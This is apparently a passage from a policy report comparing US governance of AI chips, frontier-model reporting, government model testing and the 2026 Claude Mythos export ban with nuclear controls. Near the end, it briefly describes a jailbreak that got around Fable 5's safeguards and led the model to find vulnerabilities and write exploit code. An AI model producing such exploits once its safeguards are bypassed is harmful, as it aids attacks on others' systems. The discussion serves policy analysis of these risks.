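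In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, later told lawmakers that Trump had asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang had offered 15%, and they had settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money as a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan, before they go to China.

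The written rule followed on January 15, 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse any application to send such chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The score ceiling is more than four times the 2022 threshold. AMD's MI325X, which the rule lists as an example along with the H200, falls just under it at 20,912. The newest Blackwell chips score well above it.

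An exporter's total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and the sales must not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that a banned organization can't use the chips over the internet. Most of these conditions protect American supply or check that the chips are what the exporter says they are, and none requires an inspection of the Chinese data centre.

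BIS approved licences to export 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

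Far fewer chips arrived. A Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026), and in July Kessler still called shipments minimal. Much of the resistance came from Beijing, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing admitted a first limited batch in August but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

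Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, before it stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also relayed a report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if Nvidia had sold all 600,000 that quarter, it would have earned only $4,000 for each, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in another period or the number in Hong Kong is too high.

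### Renting and smuggling

Under the export rules of 2022 and 2023, a Chinese laboratory could still train a model on banned chips by renting them in a Malaysian data centre. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, was meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days or face export restrictions. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos, which BIS considers harmless.

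"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 758 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. A cluster of that size would be almost three times the limit. The same training would take about five months with 758 chips, so the limit would slow such a project but not prevent it. This is a much looser standard than the IAEA's, since a state with less than one significant quantity of plutonium isn't supposed to be able to make a bomb.

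The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on, though American companies operating there are largely exempt. It includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. BIS normally writes its own rules, but a BIS (2026) press release described this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This unusual announcement suggests that the White House did not want to leave the matter to BIS, which had been approving H200 sales.

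Smuggling is harder to measure than renting. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. By December 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis was estimating that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so this would be about a million chips of that class. If the estimate is even roughly right, more chips bypassed the licensing system than BIS approved.

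A single intermediary may account for much of this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that others suspect the company of renting chips to Chinese customers remotely. Such renting would have been much easier to defend under the old rules than smuggling.

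### The two systems compared

| | Nuclear suppliers | AI chips and chip-making equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 48 governments, including Russia and China | The United States for chips; also the Netherlands and Japan for equipment |
| Legal basis | A treaty, plus common guidelines that members apply through their own laws | National laws only |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors check stocks in the buyer's country | Laboratory tests before some exports; companies vet their customers |
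| Number of makers | 6 to 59 for each dual-use good | 1 to 3 at many steps |
| How long the good stays useful | Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years | A few years at the frontier |
| Exemptions for money | No fee or revenue share | 15% of H20 revenue, then 25% on the H200 |

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods. Nearly all the essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and he thinks a registry of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies. Chips are also easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so a missing chip can't be mistaken for a measurement error. Governments therefore faced no technical obstacle to nuclear-style accounting for chips,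 but they have not built it.

The number of chipmakers may not stay so small. AI Frontiers calls the nuclear system an export cartel, and a cartel of chip suppliers would last only until outsiders could make the chips themselves. China is spending heavily to do this.

Membership may be the most important difference. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War because both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the chip controls mainly target China, the second-largest AI power. They more closely resemble the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc until 1994. CoCom covered computers and machine tools as well as nuclear goods, so joint export controls on a technology do not by themselves show that governments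 regard it as comparable to nuclear weapons.

Chips go out of date quickly, so lapses in a chip embargo do less lasting harm than lapses in nuclear controls. As Belfield points out, a stockpile of chips soon loses its value and the buyer has to keep coming back for more. If a country smuggles 8 kg of plutonium, the threat to other countries is permanent, whereas a thousand smuggled H100s will be ordinary hardware within a few years. But rules based on fixed numbers also go out of date quickly. The 4,800 threshold caught the best chips in the world in 2022, and by 2026 a chip with three times that score was considered old enough for the president to allow its sale.

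Nuclear suppliers have also made exceptions to their rules. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Several members hoped to sell India reactors. But India had to place its civilian reactors under safeguards, and 45 governments had to agree to the exemption, whereas in the H200 case a president and a chief executive agreed on a percentage. Trade diplomacy has also loosened other controls. BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries in September 2025, then suspended the measure for a year from November 10, after Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed a trade truce (Federal Register, 2025).

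Congress has shown more interest than the White House in treating chips like weapons. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licences for certain AI chips, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. The bill would have given Congress a review power like the one it has over arms sales, and banned Blackwell exports to China for at least two years.

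### Did the chip controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that they have held back Chinese chip manufacturing. In a December 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposing the H200 decision, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that limits on equipment and memory had kept the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and memory maker CXMT from producing the parts for advanced AI chips in large numbers. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, had relied on chips obtained illegally from Taiwan for its 910C processor. The committee took the weaker design of the next processor, the 910D, as an admission that Chinese factories could not match the 910C on their own. It also cited a report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's output.

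The committee wanted to stop the H200 sales, so it had a reason to present the controls as effective. But the applications for 3.4 million chips support its claim of a shortage, since companies with enough good domestic chips would be unlikely to ask for so many foreign ones.

The case against the controls is that they leaked badly, pushed China to replace American chips sooner, and cost American companies a large market, which Huang put at about $100 billion a year. The SemiAnalysis estimate makes it hard to maintain that smuggling was relatively small, as most assessments had found when Belfield wrote in 2024. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 also fits the argument about substitution. It kept the H200 out while Chinese companies were asking for it, which shows it had decided that independence was worth a period of scarcity. The controls probably helped to persuade it, though it might have reached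 the same decision anyway, given that China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022.

Much of the disagreement is about what the controls were for. They seem to have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China. The controls on equipment worked better than those on chips, because lithography machines are enormous, few in number and dependent on the maker's engineers, which makes them very hard to smuggle. But the controls failed to deny China the ability to train strong models. Nuclear supplier controls aim at denial and have sometimes failed too, most famously when Pakistan built its enrichment plants with parts bought in Europe. A leak matters less for AI, however, because a laboratory needs many thousands of chips, and new ones every few years, to stay at the frontier, while a country needs only a few kilograms of plutonium to become a nuclear power.

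### The score on marker 6

Chip export controls only partly resemble nuclear supplier controls, because they fall well short of joint licensing for nearly all buyers. The United States restricts chip sales on its own, mainly to China, other embargoed countries and places where it expects smuggling. It sometimes approves large sales even to China. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, has mostly relied on the American rules.

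Controls on chip-making equipment come closer to the nuclear rules. Three of the main supplier countries license it, and the Dutch and Japanese requirements formally apply to most of the world. But the three countries have no common control list, and none lets a buyer meet a license condition by accepting inspections, as a country can under the nuclear rules. The diffusion framework would have supplied the worldwide scope and some of the conditions. Even if the Trump administration had enforced it, though, it would have matched the nuclear rules only partially, because no other government had agreed to apply it.

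## US reporting rules, the safety institute and the 2024 security memorandum

The US government could use chip controls to track where hardware went, but not to learn what American companies were training on it. Between October 2023 and early 2026, it tried to find out, first by ordering the companies to report and then mostly by asking them to cooperate.

### A duty to report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Much of it concerned workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights, but one section gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at seriously dangerous tasks. Its examples were helping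 non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception.

A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own criteria, companies had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips doing 16-bit calculations. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days.

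Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which people attack a model to find its dangerous abilities.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry to support national defence. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to tell BIS each quarter about any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the training threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. It put the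 total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees.

Much of BIS's case for the rule was about supply. BIS argued that makers of military equipment would need these models, so the government had to know whether American companies were producing them and whether the models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use AI to develop weapons. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that the order stretched the Act beyond its text and history, because the Act was about producing, stockpiling and prioritizing physical goods. This objection seems too strict when applied to the survey, since the Act expressly allows studies of industry and BIS had long carried them out. It is stronger against the demand for safety-test results.

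The same Act lets the president inspect a company's "premises or property", issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony. If it covered AI developers, the government arguably already had a right to enter their laboratories. BIS instead proposed that companies report by email and answer a questionnaire.

The order gave no official the power to block the release of an unsafe model. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, made it sound stricter in an interview reported by Carrier Management (2024). He said that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release, and that companies had to "meet that bar". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) described the legal requirement more accurately, as a duty to share information.

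President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. BIS's rule was still a proposal two months earlier, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the quarterly reports never began. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* later argued that Trump had discarded a tool for spotting the risks that alarmed his administration in 2026. The criticism is fair, because the test results that companies had to report included a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities.

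### An institute that depended on consent

The US AI Safety Institute could test models itself, but only with the developer's agreement. The Biden administration had set it up after the executive order, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. On August 29, 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would study the risks and suggest improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the agreements were not legally binding. Either company could therefore presumably have withdrawn without penalty.

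In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks were to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

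*Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) interprets the change as a turn from long-term risk towards speed and competition. That fits Lutnick's language, but the centre's remit also shifted towards security. The institute's tests were supposed to cover discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate, and Lutnick's list of risks omitted both.

In September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the centre then changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists essentially the same voluntary tasks under the new name.

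CAISI had a small budget. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026 and set aside $10 million of it, about half of one percent, for CAISI, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A share of a federal technology loan brought CAISI's funds to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow. The think tank puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would have paid for about 43 of them and no computing. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. The think tank estimated that CAISI needed $84 million to do everything the administration had assigned to it.

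Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the safety institute with some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. But the article also notes that neither companies nor other agencies had any legal duty to listen to the institute.

### The 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, a year after the executive order, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25. It was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, and had a classified annex.

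Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, treated chip design, electricity for data centres and the supply of engineers, among other things, as security matters. His economic adviser Lael Brainard (2024) summed up the central idea the same day in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, saying that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be vital to national security. Biden also called helping skilled foreigners come and work on AI "a national security priority". The Atomic Energy Act had treated people mainly as a risk, with FBI checks on their loyalty. Biden still wanted vetting, but he worried more about attracting too few skilled foreigners.

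Biden's 2024 memorandum also addressed foreign spying. It gave officials 90 days to review whether intelligence agencies were paying enough attention to foreign threats against American AI, and 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would reveal training techniques or algorithmic improvements. The government would also help private laboratories protect themselves where necessary. These orders all applied to federal agencies, and none required a company to guard its weights to a set standard or get security clearances for its researchers.

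The memorandum divided the testing of models between several agencies:

| Tester | Risks | Classified? | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous misbehaviour | No | Tests of at least two unreleased models by April 22, 2025 |
| National Security Agency | Cyberattacks | Yes | Ability to test by February 21, 2025 |
| Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Partly | Ability to test by February 21, first evaluation by April 22, 2025 |
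| Energy and Homeland Security, with the institute | Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Plan by May 22, pilot project by July 21, 2025 |

Every deadline fell after Trump's inauguration, so his administration inherited the work. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but the memorandum stayed in force until he replaced it with NSPM-11 in June 2026, as Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reports.

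The nuclear tests were the closest parallel to the Atomic Energy Act. Biden assigned them to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The agency had to build facilities for classified tests and find a fast, secure way to bring companies' models into them. Its experts would question each model directly and run automated tests. They would test the model as it was and, where appropriate, after "fine-tuning", extra training that could bring out dangerous abilities. The agency had to complete its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

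The testers could use the nuclear secrets that the law calls Restricted Data, presumably because they had to know how a bomb works to tell whether a model's account of one was right. The department then had to report to the president every year on whether any corrective action was necessary, including steps to stop the disclosure of Restricted Data under the 1954 Act. Biden was thus prepared for the possibility that Zhang and Henderson raise, that nuclear secrecy law might apply to a model. But the law would apply because of what the model revealed about nuclear weapons, and papers on how to train a better model were no more restricted than before.

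The memorandum described the institute's testing as voluntary and made its target of testing two models "subject to private sector cooperation". If an agency found that a model could do serious harm, the institute would send the finding and any recommendations to the developer. The developer could still release the model unless another law prohibited it.

### Beside the nuclear regulators

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up. The NRC took over the regulation in 1975.

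| | Atomic Energy Commission, 1947 | NRC | BIS reporting scheme, 2024 | CAISI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | State monopoly over materials and plants | Binding rules and licences | Compulsory reports | None over companies |
| Right of entry | Frequent inspections | Resident inspectors at working power plants | In the Defense Production Act, but not part of the proposed rule | Access to models by agreement |
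| Power to refuse | Could refuse licences and materials | Can refuse, suspend or revoke a licence | None | None |
| Resources | About 4,000 civilian government staff and 38,000 contractor workers | About $940 million a year and more than 2,500 staff | A survey office inside BIS | About $15 million a year |

The budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is more than 60 times that of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress could close that gap in a single year. The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would get $850 million, nearly as much as the NRC, if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does.

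Funding would not give CAISI any authority. No law set out its duties or protected its independence, so the administration could change either at will. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. The nuclear commissioners, by contrast, had duties fixed by law and needed Senate confirmation.

### Early securitization or ordinary standards work?

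These measures can reasonably be seen as the early stages of securitization. The government used a Cold War defence law to make private laboratories report on their work. It defined the models of concern partly by their usefulness for making weapons, and it brought in the NSA and the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile to test them. These are everyday security practices of the kind that Baele and Thomson describe. Some of the change outlasted Biden, since Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name but kept the tests for national security risks.

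The other reading is that these measures were technical standards work with some security language attached. NIST presented the 2024 agreements as part of its 120-year history of measurement science. BIS ran its reporting scheme through a programme that already surveyed many other industries. The classified tests also had a practical explanation, because an agency needs secret information to check for nuclear or cyber secrets.

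The second reading fits the period before April 2026 better. If these measures had been a response to a threat to national survival, compulsory reporting should have been the last to go, but Trump ended it on his first day while voluntary testing continued. Congress, whose agreement any securitizing move would have needed, gave the testers only $10 million. The forecast of soft nationalization also fits poorly, because controls on laboratories became less binding, although those on chips tightened for a while. Alondra Nelson, quoted in Just Security, described Trump's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement", with much of the intervention coming through trade restrictions and industrial policy. On that view, the government was still intervening heavily in AI but had stopped requiring US companies to report what they built.

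The tests of models' nuclear knowledge are an exception that partly supports the first reading. Officials saw some of what a model might know as a grave danger, and they planned to handle it with the secrecy they used for bomb designs. But they were protecting nuclear secrets from AI, which is different from treating AI itself as a nuclear secret.

### The score on marker 5

Up to early 2026, the United States did not match marker 5, a licence before private activity. The 2023 reporting duty came closest, but a company that filed its report could keep training without waiting for an answer. The 1946 Act's reporting duty for inventors was likewise separate from its licences. BIS's proposed rule would not have changed the score, because it included no step at which an official could refuse permission. The safety institute's tests were voluntary, so they are not even a partial match. In June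 2026, after Claude Mythos had changed the debate in Washington, Executive Order 14409 revived the idea of voluntary government testing before release.

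## The US response to Claude Mythos in 2026

Between April and June 2026, the US government went from asking AI companies to cooperate to banning one of them from providing its two newest models to foreigners. The ban, which lasted 18 days, was the closest the government came to nuclear-style control of frontier AI between 2020 and 2026.

### A model Anthropic would not sell

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and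 JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so outside tests matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks in exercises that involve breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden "flag". No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a company network, a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute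 concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, and that its success against well-defended ones was unknown.

The research group Epoch AI then compiled all the public evidence it could find. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting one, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. On exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

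The model's benefit for finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. The model found one minor flaw for the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

US officials were reacting to a real advance, but it amounted to perhaps half a year of ordinary progress. Other companies could expect to reach the same level within months, so restricting Anthropic alone could not have held the capability back for long.

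### First access, then objections

At first, the administration wanted to use Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, visited the White House on April 17, while officials were seeking wider government access. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government systems, was using the model by the end of April.

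Anthropic then proposed to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's work. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The fear of misuse had some basis, because a few unauthorized users from a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

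Although the White House objected without issuing an order, it was asking for a say in who could have a private company's product, partly to ensure the government had enough of it. The Atomic Energy Commission had the legal power to decide who could have plutonium.

### The order Trump postponed

On May 21, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. The heads of the leading AI companies were due to attend, and some guests were already on their flights. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House AI czar, had phoned Trump that morning and passed on a concern in the industry that voluntary testing would become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that the country was leading China and that he didn't want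 to get in the way of that lead.

Trump's coalition was divided over the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign it, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had asked for mandatory testing. The draft only asked companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release, and it disclaimed any power to compel them.

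Critics of the draft objected that testers might face a long queue, since companies had recently released six leading models in three months. They also said that officials would use a secret test to help choose which companies got early access, which would let them favor some over others. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought these drawbacks were acceptable. They complained that the administration's AI policy now went no further than voluntary cooperation, and warned that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure when a threat appeared. Less than three weeks later it did so, and its response went beyond voluntary cooperation.

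### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, found only two notable changes from the May draft. The new order cut the 90-day period to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

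Most of the order, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about protecting computer systems. It created, for example, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The part on AI models is section 3, which gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

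1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of a model's cyber abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on exceeds the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
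4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

So the 30 days come before the first release to any outsiders, and the public launch could be much later. The government has to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property while it has access.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But it does not forbid a licence requirement under another law, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already had. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days later.

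### The June 12 directive

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, and Anthropic described it as "safe for general use". The US government and the British institute had helped test those safeguards before the launch.

In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the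 order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

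The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found for Fable 5. Their report had reached officials. Once jailbroken, the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm this when he testified to a House committee in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

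Anthropic thought the evaluation was wrong. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the ban denied America's allies something they could get from China. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks.

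Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimizing the problem, but the government published no technical case against which to check its account. The best defence of the directive is probably that, even if these particular flaws didn't matter much, an official could reasonably have worried about the next one. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and someone had found a gap in them within days of the launch. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This worry would have been a reason to restrict Fable 5, but hardly Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and already went only to selected partners.

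### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment that sold to China. Applying one to an AI model was new, and the legal basis for doing so had two weaknesses.

The first weakness was the range of people the letter covered. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal authorities in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used this regulation to cover every foreigner,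 including Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's foreign engineers.

The other weakness was the idea that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules on deemed exports, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is legally an export to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 sends questions and gets answers without ever receiving the model weights, and BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would seem unnecessary if BIS already had it.

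Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce might reply that access to a model may leak some of the technology. A foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay finds the argument unconvincing because the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to its source code. Commerce's position was stronger for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly.

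Within a week, members of the House questioned the new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The choice of law also explains why the ban was based on nationality, which was odd if the danger was that hackers could get past the safeguards, since American hackers could do so too. The tool Commerce had was export law, which reaches only foreigners. Congress had passed nothing for AI like the Atomic Energy Act, which had given the government direct power over Americans.

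### How the ban ended

Lutnick relaxed the ban in two steps. On June 26 he allowed a list of named organizations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list included only American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so allied governments and companies still had to wait.

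On June 30 he withdrew the requirement altogether. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the letter, which stated that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

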